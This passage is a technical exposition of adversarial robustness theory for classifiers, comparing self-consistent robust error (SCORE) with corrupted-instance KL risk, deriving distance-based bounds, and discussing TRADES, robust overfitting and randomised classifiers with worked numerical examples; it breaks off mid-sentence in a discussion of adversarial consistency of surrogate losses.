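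The paradox shows that corrupted-instance KL risk does not measure closeness to the true labelling. Whether this is a fault depends on what the label describes. If it records a fact about the original, as with the smudged cheque, the original's label is the right target and the model should hedge between the possible originals. If it describes the content of the picture in front of the model, as it usually does in image benchmarks, a slightly blurrier cat should get slightly less certain probabilities, and SCORE is the better definition. Even in the first case, the constant model is right only if the attacker tampers with the inputs. On untouched inputs, it is 0.063 nats worse than the true labelling.

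### Hard labels and label probabilities

Pang and colleagues accept the constant-label assumption for the hard label. Under this assumption, corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk are equal and the true labelling minimizes both, so they still evaluate their models with ordinary robust accuracy.

Pang and colleagues object that when a trainer replaces the error count with a divergence, the assumption that the most probable class stays the same becomes a much stronger demand that the whole distribution stays the same. They call this demand local invariance, and it requires p_θ(y|x') to equal p_d(y|x) for every x' in B(x). Because neighbouring balls overlap, a model that met it exactly would have to output the same probabilities along any chain of data points in which each lies in the next one's ball. Real models can only compromise, and Pang and colleagues describe the result as an "overcorrection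 towards smoothness".

SCORE replaces local invariance with local equivariance, meaning that p_θ(y|x') should follow p_d(y|x') as x' moves. If the true probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.6 between two images, the prediction should fall by the same amount. Local invariance also requires B(x) to be small enough for the copied label to remain reasonable. SCORE removes this restriction because the true labelling is optimal for any set B(x), so the set could also include distant images with a similar meaning.

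The argument matters in practice only if label probabilities shift within the balls that researchers use. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that they do. They describe adversarial training as creating label noise, because each perturbed image keeps the label drawn for the original. They prove that the share of wrong labels is at least the average total variation distance between the true label distributions at x and x', up to a sampling error that shrinks as the dataset grows. With two classes, this distance is the difference in the probability of class 1. In the two-point example it is 0.3, so an attacker who swaps a and b mislabels at least about 30% of the training examples.

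Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how far an attack shifts the true probabilities. The bound grows with the radius and the uncertainty of the original labels. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the true labelling. It also assumes that the probability of the original label curves upwards in every direction around x, which is a strong condition.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 provides indirect support. They perturbed 5,000 training images once, kept the original labels, and trained a network on this fixed set in the ordinary way. With a large radius, such as 16/255, the network overfitted, meaning that its test error began to rise during training. It did not overfit on the unperturbed images, or on images with much larger random noise. Label noise would explain this pattern, but they did not measure the label probabilities, and 16/255 is twice the usual radius.

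Another way to avoid the paradox is to keep the original label and restrict the attacker. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study two-class problems in which the probability of class 1 is a function of a score g(x). They call an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but leaves g the same. Their "consistent robust error" is an error count over these perturbations only:

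average over (x, y) of [ max over x' in B(x) with g(x') = g(x) of 1{ŷ(x') ≠ y} ]

Here ŷ(x') is the class the model predicts at x'. In the two-point example, the attacker has no allowed move because the probabilities at a and b differ. More generally, such an attacker can never make the true labelling perform worse, because the labelling's output depends only on g.

When the true score and the model's score are both weighted sums of the inputs, with weights w* and ŵ respectively, the restriction lets the attacker move an input only at right angles to w*. If perturbations are measured by Euclidean length and labels contain no noise, the consistent robust error at radius ε equals the ordinary robust error at radius ρε, where ρ is the sine of the angle between ŵ and w*. The restriction therefore halves the attacker's effective radius at an angle of 30 degrees and reduces it to zero at an angle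 of zero.

A drawback of the restriction is that it excludes a perturbation that lowers the true probability of "panda" from 0.999 to 0.998, even if the model then answers "gibbon". Vilucchio and colleagues recognise this and treat their measure as a lower bound on vulnerability to attacks that preserve the hard label, and the usual robust error as an upper bound. Their measure also requires knowledge of g, which nobody has for photographs.

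### The KL form and the original objective

Pang and colleagues direct their criticism at corrupted-instance KL risk, but Mądry and colleagues wrote their objective with a cross-entropy loss on individual labels. An appendix by Pang and colleagues argues that the two are equivalent. Written out with cross-entropy, they are:

original form = average over x of [ Σ p_d(y|x) · max over x' in B(x) of −ln p_θ(y|x') ]

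KL form = average over x of [ max over x' in B(x) of Σ p_d(y|x) · (−ln p_θ(y|x')) ] − average entropy

The entropy term is again that of p_d(y|x) and has no effect on training. The remaining difference is the order of the sum and the maximum. In the original form, the attacker sees the label before picking the worst x' for it, while in the KL form the attacker must pick one x' for each input, knowing only the label probabilities. An attacker who sees the label can do at least as much damage, so the original form is never smaller than the KL form plus the average entropy.

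In the two-point example, the average entropy is 0.499. Adding the worst-case divergence of 0.269 gives the true labelling a score of 0.768 in the KL form. In the original form, an attacker who sees class 1 moves to b, where the true labelling gives that class probability 0.6, and an attacker who sees class 0 moves to a, where that class has probability 0.1. Class 1 occurs 75% of the time, so the score is 0.75 × 0.511 + 0.25 × 2.303 ≈ 0.959. The constant model that gives class 1 probability 0.75 is the best model in both forms, with a score of 0.562 in each.

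Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the sum and the maximum cannot simply change places, but they argue that a sum and a gradient can. The two objectives can then be regarded as having the same update directions under gradient-based training. This argument holds only if the same x' is the worst case for every label. Otherwise, the original form takes the gradients for different labels at different points, and the updates differ.

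The best models can differ as well. Take four equally likely points in a row, each of which has only itself and its immediate neighbours in its ball, with true probabilities of class 1 equal to 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Compare a stepped model that outputs 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25 with a constant model that outputs 0.5. With the average entropy added to the KL form, the scores are:

| Model | KL form | Original form |
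|---|---|---|
| Stepped (0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.562 | 0.837 |
| Constant 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The stepped model is the best possible in the KL form, and the constant is the best possible in the original. The difference arises at the two middle points. An attacker who sees the label can always find a neighbour, or the point itself, where the stepped model gives that label only 0.25. An attacker who has to choose before the label comes up succeeds for one label but leaves the other with 0.75. (The true labelling scores infinity in both forms, because it gives class 0 a probability of zero at the first point, which is in the second point's ball.)

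The two forms agree when labels are one-hot, meaning that one class has probability 1, because the sum then has a single term and the entropy is zero. A training set with one label per image has such labels, so the two objectives are the same on a fixed training set. But if the true labelling is one-hot and constant within each ball, it scores zero and there is no paradox. The self-consistency argument therefore needs uncertain labels, and with uncertain labels the equivalence can fail. Results about the best model for corrupted-instance KL risk thus do not automatically hold for the objective that people train with. The original objective also ranks the true labelling below a constant in both examples.

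### Two one-dimensional demonstrations

Pang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-class problem that can be plotted because the input is a single number. They choose the true labelling themselves, so they can compute both risks directly. The ball around x contains every x' within a distance of 1, and the model is a small neural network with two hidden layers.

Pang and colleagues train one network on each risk for 500 steps, using 60,000 samples, which is enough to approximate the average over x well. The network trained on corrupted-instance KL risk learns a curve that differs visibly from the true labelling. The one trained on SCORE follows the true labelling closely, and they attribute the small remaining gap to the network's limited capacity. More data would not bring the first network closer to the true labelling, because its target is a different curve. They add that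 it is hard to derive a formula for this target curve, even for simple true labellings.

The other demonstration uses only six samples and adds a network trained on the standard KL error. This comparison tests whether SCORE's attacker is useful, since the standard KL error already leads to the true labelling with unlimited data and a flexible model. Pang and colleagues report that SCORE extracts more information from the six samples than the standard error does.

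This advantage depends on knowledge that a real learner lacks. The standard KL error uses the true probabilities at six points. SCORE uses them at every point within a distance of 1 of those six, so training gives the network the correct answer across whole intervals. The 60,000-sample result fairly illustrates where each objective leads, but the six-sample result shows the value of knowing the true labelling near the data more than the value of a worst-case objective. Pang and colleagues note that SCORE can still produce a trade-off between accuracy and robustness when there is too little data.

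### Why SCORE cannot be minimised directly

Outside such toy problems, nobody knows the true labelling, and SCORE needs it in the search for the worst x'. For corrupted-instance KL risk, the true distribution stays fixed at x while x' moves, so only the model's output changes and the gradient that PGD follows is easy to compute. For SCORE both distributions change:

gradient = Σ p_d(y|x') · [ −∇ ln p_θ(y|x') + ∇ ln p_d(y|x') · (ln p_d(y|x') − ln p_θ(y|x')) ]

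The symbol ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to each input value. The first term inside the brackets is the model's gradient. The second contains ∇ ln p_d(y|x'), which describes how the true label probabilities change with the image. This gradient can't be computed from a dataset, because a dataset supplies only samples from the true labelling and not a function that can be differentiated.

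Pang and colleagues tried to estimate the missing gradient. Bayes' rule splits it into two parts:

∇ ln p_d(y|x) = ∇ ln p_d(x|y) − ∇ ln p_d(x)

Each term on the right is a gradient that describes how the density of images changes around x, either within one class or overall. Score matching is a standard way to train a network to estimate such gradients, and image generators use it. The "score" in its name is this gradient, and the acronym SCORE alludes to it. The estimates were good enough to generate high-quality images but varied too much to help train a classifier, and Pang and colleagues did not pursue the approach further. They still regard it as a promising and principled way to minimise SCORE.

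*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) later used the same subtraction. It takes both terms from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and uses the difference as a target for the classifier's input gradients instead of minimising SCORE. Because diffusion models estimate the gradients for noisy versions of an image, the method has to assume that moderate noise barely changes the label probabilities.

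Even with a good estimate of the gradient, the training step needs the probabilities p_d(y|x') as its target once the attack has found x', and the dataset has no label for x'. For many perturbed images it is unclear what these probabilities are, because the data distribution defines them only where images occur, and a photograph with adversarial noise added may never occur naturally. Someone then has to extend the true labelling to such images, for example by asking people what they see. Pang and colleagues avoid estimating the true labelling by replacing KL divergence with a distance, which lets them bound SCORE using quantities they can train on.

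## What changes when KL divergence is replaced by another measure

Pang and colleagues bound SCORE with corrupted-instance risk, which needs only the labels in the dataset. Their proof requires a measure that behaves like a distance, and KL divergence does not.

### How KL divergence differs from a distance

A distance D(P, Q) is zero only when P and Q are equal, has the same value in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that D(P, Q) is at most D(P, S) + D(S, Q) for any third distribution S. KL divergence has only the first of these properties. It also has no upper limit.

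KL divergence is asymmetric, so the order of its arguments affects which points an attacker targets. If the true labelling comes first, the attacker gains most where the model gives almost no probability to a label that can occur. If the model comes first, the attacker gains most where the model gives probability to a label that almost never occurs.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so one point in the ball can dominate the whole risk. In the four-point example of the previous section, a single zero probability gave the true labelling an infinite corrupted-instance KL risk. The same labelling has a risk of 1 under the ℓ1 distance, which sums the absolute differences in probability over all labels and never exceeds 2.

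The failure of the triangle inequality matters most for SCORE. If we denote each two-class distribution by its probability of class 1, KL(0.9||0.6) is 0.226, but the two steps through 0.75 sum to only 0.072 + 0.050 = 0.122. The direct divergence can even be infinite when both steps are small. Suppose the data consist of one photograph x that is certainly a cat, and the ball around x contains an x' where the true probability of "cat" is 0.999. A model that gives "cat" probability 1 throughout the ball has a corrupted-instance KL risk of zero, and the divergence between the true label distributions at x and x' is only KL(1||0.999) ≈ 0.001. Yet the model's SCORE is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a label whose true probability at x' is 0.001.

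### Bounds on SCORE for any distance

For a distance D, let R and SCORE be the corrupted-instance risk and the self-consistent robust error with D in place of KL divergence, and let C measure how much the true labelling itself varies in the ball:

C = average over x of [ max over x' in B(x) of D(p_d(y|x), p_d(y|x')) ]

C is the true labelling's own corrupted-instance risk. It depends on the data and the ball, so training can't change it. Pang and colleagues prove that:

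|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

The proof applies the triangle inequality to three distributions: the truth at x (T), the truth at x' (T') and the prediction at x' (M').

1. D(T', M') ≤ D(T', T) + D(T, M'). The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so maximising each term over the ball and averaging over x gives SCORE ≤ C + R.
2. D(T, M') ≤ D(T, T') + D(T', M'), which gives R ≤ C + SCORE in the same way.
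3. D(T, T') ≤ D(T, M') + D(M', T'), which gives C ≤ R + SCORE.

Steps 2 and 3 together are the lower bound. Symmetry is needed too, because the steps use D(T, T') and D(T', T) interchangeably.

We can check this with the two-point example, where the true probabilities of class 1 are 0.9 and 0.6. For two classes, the ℓ1 distance is twice the difference in the probability of class 1, so C = 2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.6.

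| Model | R | Lower bound | SCORE | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labelling | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Constant 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Constant 0.45 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The paradox remains with a different measure, because the constant 0.75 still has a lower R than the true labelling. R = C is necessary for a SCORE of zero but not sufficient, since the constant 0.45 also has R = C and its SCORE is 0.9.

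Pang and colleagues use the upper bound, R + C, to justify training on R in place of SCORE. This justification is limited because the bound is never less than C, so it can't guarantee a SCORE below C however far R falls. The bounds are useful when the true labelling hardly varies within the balls, since C is then close to zero and the two risks are nearly equal. Nobody can compute C for a photograph dataset, though Pang and colleagues expect it to be larger for more complex data.

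### Squared error and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Pang and colleagues found in their experiments that plain distances did not work well as training losses, and they attribute this to the losses' slow growth. The logarithm in KL divergence produces large gradients for examples the model has barely learned, and a plain distance lacks this emphasis.

Another difficulty is that when labels are sampled, training on ℓ1 distance leads to the hard label instead of the true probabilities, even without an attacker. The blurred photograph has a true probability of 0.8 for "cat". If a model gives "cat" probability q, its ℓ1 distance is 2(1 − q) from a "cat" label and 2q from a "dog" label. The average over sampled labels is 1.6 − 1.2q, which is smallest at q = 1.

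Pang and colleagues extend their theorem to losses that grow faster. Let φ be an increasing convex function, such as the square, and let R_φ be the corrupted-instance risk with φ(D) in place of D. Then:

|SCORE − C| ≤ φ⁻¹(R_φ)

SCORE and C still use the plain distance, so the earlier bounds imply that |SCORE − C| ≤ R. Because φ is increasing, the same x' maximises D and φ(D), and because φ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives φ(R) ≤ R_φ. Applying φ⁻¹ to both sides gives R ≤ φ⁻¹(R_φ), and therefore |SCORE − C| ≤ φ⁻¹(R_φ).

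Squared error sums the squared differences in probability over the labels, so it is the square of the straight-line (ℓ2) distance. In the two-point example, the constant 0.75 has a squared-error risk of 0.045, whose square root is 0.212. Its SCORE under ℓ2 distance is also 0.212, and C is 0.424, so the bound holds with equality.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average M:

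JS(P||Q) = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(Q||M)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693. Its square root is a distance, so the theorem covers it too. But only squared error behaves like cross-entropy on sampled labels. For the blurred photograph, the average squared error is smallest at q = 0.8, while the average Jensen-Shannon divergence is smallest at about 0.94.

### What carries over to KL divergence and TRADES

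Pinsker's inequality, ½‖P − Q‖₁² ≤ KL(P||Q), connects KL divergence to ℓ1 distance. With the square as φ, Pang and colleagues obtain a bound for the usual objective:

|SCORE − C| ≤ √(2 · corrupted-instance KL risk)

SCORE and C are again ℓ1 quantities. For the constant 0.75, the left side of the inequality is 0.3 and the right side is √(2 × 0.063) ≈ 0.356. The inequality is also consistent with the cat example, where the KL version of SCORE was infinite but the ℓ1 version was only 0.002.

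Distances also tie corrupted-instance risk to TRADES, which adds the model's ordinary error to β times the largest change in its own output. If both terms use the same distance and β is at least 1, then:

R ≤ TRADES ≤ (1 + 2β) · R

The left side holds because the distance from the truth at x to the prediction at x' is at most the distance from the truth at x to the prediction at x plus the change in prediction. The right side holds because the change in prediction is at most the sum of two distances from the truth at x, neither of which exceeds the maximum in R. Pang and colleagues call the objectives equivalent in this sense, but at the common setting β = 6 the factor in the inequality is 13. The inequality ensures that if one objective approaches zero, so does the other. When the true labelling varies between overlapping balls, neither objective can reach zero, and their best models may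 differ.

### A prediction about overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training for too long can make a network less robust on test images. On CIFAR-10, their network's robust test error, which is its error on test images under attack, fell to 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and observed it on three other image datasets. It also affects TRADES, whose robust test error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Stopping ordinary PGD training at its best point was enough to match TRADES's published result of 43.4%.

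Pang and colleagues use the bounds to suggest an explanation. While R is above C, lowering R reduces both bounds on SCORE. Once R is below C, the lower bound is C − R, which grows as training lowers R further. At that stage the model is smoother than the true labelling and is moving away from it.

They demonstrate this on their one-dimensional problem, where they know the true labelling. With ℓ2 distance, C was about 0.12. SCORE fell for roughly the first 100 steps, then rose once R had dropped below 0.12, although R was still falling. When they trained on KL divergence, SCORE began to rise when the corrupted-instance KL risk reached about the true labelling's value. The Pinsker bound implies only that training should stop before the risk reaches C²/2, which is never higher than the true labelling's KL risk. In the two-point example, C²/2 is 0.18 and the true labelling's KL risk is 0.269.

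This mechanism does not fully match what Rice and colleagues saw. In the toy problem, SCORE rises while corrupted-instance risk keeps falling, but on CIFAR-10, corrupted-instance error rises on the test images. A model that is merely approaching the minimum of corrupted-instance risk should improve by that measure on both training and test images. To explain the rise in test error, the mechanism would have to be combined with some further difference between the two sets. Pang and colleagues don't regard the explanation as conclusive.

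### Rival explanations of robust overfitting

Memorisation would create the missing difference. Dong and colleagues argue that labels copied to perturbed images are noisy and that the network eventually memorises the wrong ones. They replaced each copied label with a mixture of the softened prediction of an earlier adversarially trained network at x' (weighted 80%) and the copied label (20%). Between the best and last checkpoints, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.93 percentage points with the copied labels and by 0.25 points with the mixture. This is good evidence that the labels matter, although softened labels could also discourage memorisation without being closer to the truth.

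Dong and colleagues also trained a fairly large network for far longer than usual, and its robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. Ordinary networks trained on many wrong labels show the same second descent. Pang and colleagues' lower bound gives no reason to expect this recovery, since it keeps rising as R falls.

Researchers disagree about which training images cause the overfitting. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes it to hard examples near the decision boundary, whose one-hot labels are too confident for their perturbed versions. It finds that largely the same examples are hard for two different models, with a rank correlation of 0.85. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) attributes the overfitting to some examples with small losses, and eliminates it by raising their loss so that the network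 can't fit them. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes the damage to memorised noise in the training data, and finds that test images lose their robustness even though the network still classifies their clean versions correctly.

The perturbation radius does little to distinguish these accounts. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* finds no robust overfitting at a small radius, and *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds less of it at 2/255 than at larger radii. Both label noise and Pang and colleagues' mechanism would produce this pattern, the latter because C never decreases as the perturbation ball grows.

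A case in which the true labelling doesn't vary is more informative. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, study linear regression in which the correct output is an exact weighted sum of Gaussian inputs. The attacker may only move an input at right angles to the true weights, so the correct output never changes and C is zero. Let p be the size of the error in the learned weights along the true direction, and o the size of the error at right angles to it. The robust risk at radius ε is:

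p² + (1 + ε²)o² + ε · o · √(8(p² + o²)/π)

Without an attacker, the risk is just p² + o², and with noiseless data the best model fits the training examples exactly. An attacker makes o contribute more to the risk. A penalty on large weights prevents an exact fit, but a small penalty reduces o faster than it increases p, so the penalised model has lower robust risk than the one that fits exactly.

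This result proves that an exact fit can harm robustness even when no labels are wrong and the true labelling doesn't vary, but these factors may still matter on CIFAR-10. Donhauser and colleagues trained their regression models without perturbations, and the perturbations they used to train their logistic classifiers can change the true label. A larger radius also increases the weight on o here, which is another reason we can't use the effect of the radius to choose between the explanations. The combined evidence fits a general problem of overfitting that copied labels make worse. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists other explanations, based on training stability and on what networks can represent.

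### Rényi divergence for randomised classifiers

Other researchers use divergences to measure whether a classifier's output is stable. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, study classifiers that add random noise. Each input x produces a distribution m(x) over labels, and the classifier draws its answer from it. They generalise prediction-change risk to:

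Pr over x [ some x' in B(x) has D(m(x'), m(x)) > δ ]

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) uses the stricter condition that D(m(x), m(x')) is at most δ for every input x and every x' in the ball around x, where D is any distance or divergence and δ is the tolerated change.

The 2019 paper names three criteria for choosing D: it should suit the task, control many other measures, and be easy to compute. Total variation distance, which is half the ℓ1 distance, suits classification best. It is the smallest possible probability that two labels, one drawn from each distribution, will differ. But it can be hard to compute, so Pinot and colleagues choose Rényi divergence:

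D_α(P||Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)]^α

The order α is greater than 1. Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio P(y)/Q(y) as α grows without limit. For P = (0.8, 0.2) and Q = (0.6, 0.4), the KL divergence is 0.092, the value at order 2 is 0.154, and the limit for large α is 0.288. Rényi divergence never decreases as α increases, so a guarantee at a high order also covers lower orders, and it limits total variation distance as well.

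These divergences also obey the data processing inequality: passing two random inputs through the same function can't increase the divergence between them. It is therefore enough to add noise to the image and calculate the divergence there, whatever network comes next. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a perturbation of Euclidean length t:

Rényi divergence ≤ α · t²/(2σ²)

total variation distance ≤ 2Φ(t/(2σ)) − 1

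Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If t equals σ, the second bound is 0.383.

The 2021 paper turns such tolerances into limits on the error rate under attack. Under total variation distance, the probability of any event, including a wrong answer, can change by at most δ. This gives:

error rate under attack ≤ error rate + δ

If t = σ, an attack can therefore cost at most 38.3 percentage points of accuracy. For Rényi divergence, Pinot and colleagues prove:

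error rate under attack ≤ (e^δ · error rate)^((α − 1)/α)

With an error rate of 10% and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 33% at order 2 and 14% at order 10. The limit is useless for KL divergence because its exponent falls to zero at α = 1. A KL tolerance still gives a guarantee through Pinsker's inequality, which limits the increase in the error rate to √(δ/2). Higher orders give a tighter limit for a fixed δ, but the same Gaussian noise gives a larger δ as α rises. More noise reduces δ but also lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 95% to 82% on CIFAR-10 as σ rose from 0.01 to 0.5 in the 2019 experiments.

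The same condition already existed in privacy research. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) points out that Rényi differential privacy also limits the divergence between an algorithm's outputs on two similar inputs. In privacy research, the inputs are databases that differ in one record rather than images that differ by a perturbation. Noise mechanisms designed for privacy can therefore serve as defences against adversarial examples.

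All of these conditions compare the classifier with itself, so they only limit how much worse it gets under attack. A constant classifier therefore again passes with δ = 0. The true labelling, used as a randomised classifier, may fail. In the two-point example, it fails for any total variation tolerance below 0.3. More generally, it fails on any dataset when the tolerance is below half of the ℓ1 value of C.

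## Whether a low worst-case divergence guarantees correct labels

A divergence compares whole sets of probabilities, but people who use a classifier usually act on the one class it picks. A small divergence guarantees the right class where the true probabilities clearly favour it, but much less where two classes nearly tie. Near-ties are also a problem in training, because common losses barely penalise them and an attacker can exploit them.

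### A threshold for single predictions

Let P be a set of label probabilities whose top class i leads every other class by at least g. Suppose that a second set Q has a different top class j, so that Q(j) ≥ Q(i). Then:

g ≤ P(i) − P(j) ≤ [P(i) − Q(i)] + [Q(j) − P(j)] ≤ ‖P − Q‖₁

The second step adds Q(j) − Q(i), which is nonnegative, and the ℓ1 distance includes both bracketed differences. Pinsker's inequality then gives KL(P||Q) ≥ g²/2, so the top class cannot change if the divergence is below g²/2. The ℓ1 distance is symmetric, so the same threshold applies to KL(Q||P).

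GoogLeNet gave the original panda photograph a 57.7% probability of "panda", at least 15.4 percentage points more than any other class. A divergence below 0.012 nats could not have changed the predicted class, but the attack produced a divergence of at least 2.18 nats.

A divergence above the threshold may or may not change the class. Moving from (0.999, 0.001) to (0.6, 0.4) costs 0.50 nats and leaves the top class alone, while about 0.005 nats is enough to tip (0.55, 0.45). With two classes, the cheapest way to produce a tie is to move to (0.5, 0.5), which costs ln 2 − H(P):

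| P | Lead g | Threshold g²/2 | Exact cost of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.368 |
| (0.999, 0.001) | 0.998 | 0.498 | 0.685 |

The threshold is almost exact for near-ties and conservative for confident predictions. A third class makes it more conservative. The tie with the smallest divergence then replaces the top two probabilities with their mean and leaves the others unchanged. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), that divergence is 0.007 nats, although the lead is again 0.1.

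If P is the model's own output at x, we can calculate g from it. If the second term of TRADES is below g²/2 at x, the model's prediction is the same throughout the ball. This guarantee requires the true maximum over the ball, which a PGD search may miss. If P is the true labelling, g is usually unknown.

### What a small SCORE guarantees

At a perturbed input x', let i be the class with the highest true probability and j the class that the model picks. Following the model instead of the Bayes classifier lowers accuracy at x' by p_d(i|x') − p_d(j|x'). The argument above, with the true probabilities as P and the model's as Q, limits this loss:

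accuracy lost at x' ≤ √(2 · KL(p_d(y|x') || p_θ(y|x')))

Now let an attacker pick the worst point in each ball. Because the square root is concave, Jensen's inequality gives:

average over x of [ max over x' in B(x) of accuracy lost at x' ] ≤ √(2 · SCORE)

If SCORE is 0.005, the model is on average at most 10 percentage points less accurate than the Bayes classifier, even at the worst points.

The square root makes this a weak guarantee, since halving the permitted loss of accuracy requires cutting the divergence to a quarter. But the actual loss can be close to the bound when two labels are almost equally likely. If the true probabilities are (0.55, 0.45) and the model outputs (0.499, 0.501), the divergence is 0.0052, the bound is 0.102 and the actual loss is 0.1.

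Switching to another loss would not give a faster rate in general. A loss is strictly proper if its average is smallest only when the prediction equals the true probabilities, as with cross-entropy and squared error. For a broad class of strictly proper losses, Bao and Takatsu (2024) prove in *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* that the distance between true and predicted probabilities cannot shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss. For cross-entropy, the excess loss is the KL divergence.

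A small SCORE does not limit error-region risk, which counts every disagreement with the true hard label, however little it reduces accuracy. Suppose the true probability of class 1 is 0.51 everywhere and the model outputs 0.49. SCORE is only 0.0008, but the model picks the wrong class at every point, so its error-region risk is 1. Its accuracy is 49%, compared with 51% for a model that always picks the right class.

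Excluding near-ties restores a bound. If the true lead is at least g throughout a ball, the model can pick a wrong class there only if the divergence reaches g²/2 somewhere. By Markov's inequality, the share of inputs whose worst divergence is that large is at most SCORE divided by g²/2. Therefore:

error-region risk ≤ 2 · SCORE/g² + Pr over x [ B(x) contains a point with a true lead below g ]

With SCORE = 0.01 and g = 0.5, the first term is 0.08, but the second term can be large. If the true probabilities vary continuously, any ball in which the hard label changes must contain an exact tie, and the second term counts every such ball. The bound is therefore useful mainly where the hard label is constant across the ball, and there error-region and corrupted-instance risk are equal.

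The condition is weaker for corrupted-instance KL risk because it compares every prediction with the truth at x. The same argument then limits corrupted-instance risk using only the lead at x, whatever the true labelling is elsewhere in the ball.

### Natural error, boundary error and the TRADES bound

TRADES approaches the problem from the error count. Zhang and colleagues develop their theory for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1 and a score f(x) whose sign is the predicted class. Their "robust error" is corrupted-instance risk measured against sampled labels, and "natural error" is their name for the ordinary error rate. The split behind TRADES is exact:

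robust error = natural error + boundary error

Boundary error includes only correctly classified inputs near the decision boundary. The earlier bound, error rate plus prediction-change risk, is looser because it counts an input twice if the model misclassifies it and a perturbation can change the prediction.

In the three-bit example, the perfect classifier has a natural error of 0 and a boundary error of 1/2. The "always false" classifier has a natural error of 1/8 and a boundary error of 0.

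Both parts are error counts, so Zhang and colleagues replace each with something smooth. Let φ be a margin loss, which takes y·f(x) as its input and falls as the score moves towards the correct side. The logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), for example, is cross-entropy for two classes. Their bound is:

robust error − Bayes error ≤ ψ⁻¹(excess surrogate loss) + average over x of [ max over x' in B(x) of φ(f(x)·f(x')/λ) ]

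1. The first term limits the natural error. The excess surrogate loss is the model's average φ on unperturbed data minus the lowest possible average. The function ψ(g) converts a lead into the excess loss that a wrong answer must cost, which is g itself for the hinge loss max(1 − α, 0). For the logistic loss it is the exact cost of a tie from the table above, measured in bits instead of nats.
2. The second term limits the boundary error. If the decision boundary crosses the ball, some x' has a score of zero or of the opposite sign to f(x). The product f(x)·f(x') is then at most zero, and φ is at least 1 there, because Zhang and colleagues assume φ(0) ≥ 1.

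They describe this as the tightest possible upper bound "uniform over all probability distributions and measurable predictors". They support this with a matching lower bound. For any target value of the left side between 0 and 1, they can construct a distribution, a score function and a λ that bring the two sides arbitrarily close. So no tighter formula of this kind can hold for every distribution, but the two sides may still be far apart on a particular dataset.

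Zhang and colleagues checked the tightness of the bound by training a network to distinguish 1s from 3s in MNIST at ε = 0.1. The upper bound exceeded the robust error by only 0.006 to 0.007, but the robust error was itself only 0.0057 to 0.0066, so the bound was about twice the error.

A tight bound also does not mean that minimising the right side finds the most robust classifier. The left side subtracts the attack-free Bayes error, so it cannot reach zero when every classifier has a higher error than this under attack. The training objective departs further from the theorem by dropping ψ⁻¹ and relying on λ to compensate. Zhang and colleagues call the extension to more than two classes a heuristic.

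### Low loss and minimal loss

For the adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues, a low value is enough to guarantee few errors. If the model picks a wrong class at x', it gives the true label a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy there is at least ln 2. With any number of classes, this gives:

robust error ≤ worst-case cross-entropy / ln 2

A worst-case cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore means that an attacker succeeds on at most 14.4% of inputs. But uncertain labels can keep the loss well above zero. In the two-point example, where the true probabilities of class 1 are 0.9 and 0.6, no model can get its loss below 0.562. The bound is then 81%, although the best model is wrong only 25% of the time.

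When the minimum worst-case loss is high, the useful question is whether a model close to that minimum also has close to the lowest possible robust error. Learning theorists call a surrogate loss adversarially consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of models whose worst-case loss approaches its minimum also has a robust error that approaches its minimum. The definition assumes unlimited data and usually allows any score function.

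Without an attacker, a convex margin loss has the corresponding property whenever it slopes downwards at zero, as the logistic and hinge losses do. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex margin loss has this property when there is an attacker.

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, adapt a counterexample from that work. The two classes are equally common and have the same uniform distribution over a ball of radius R, so an input carries no information about its label. The attacker may move an input by up to 2R, which is enough to reach any point in the ball from any other. Suppose a model's score is 1/n at the centre and −1/n everywhere else. The attacker moves positive inputs away from the centre and negative inputs onto it, so every prediction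 is wrong.

The loss hardly registers this. Every attacked input has a score of 1/n on the wrong side of zero, so the worst-case loss is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. No model can do better than φ(0) here, because convexity makes the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) at least φ(0). For the logistic loss, the numbers are:

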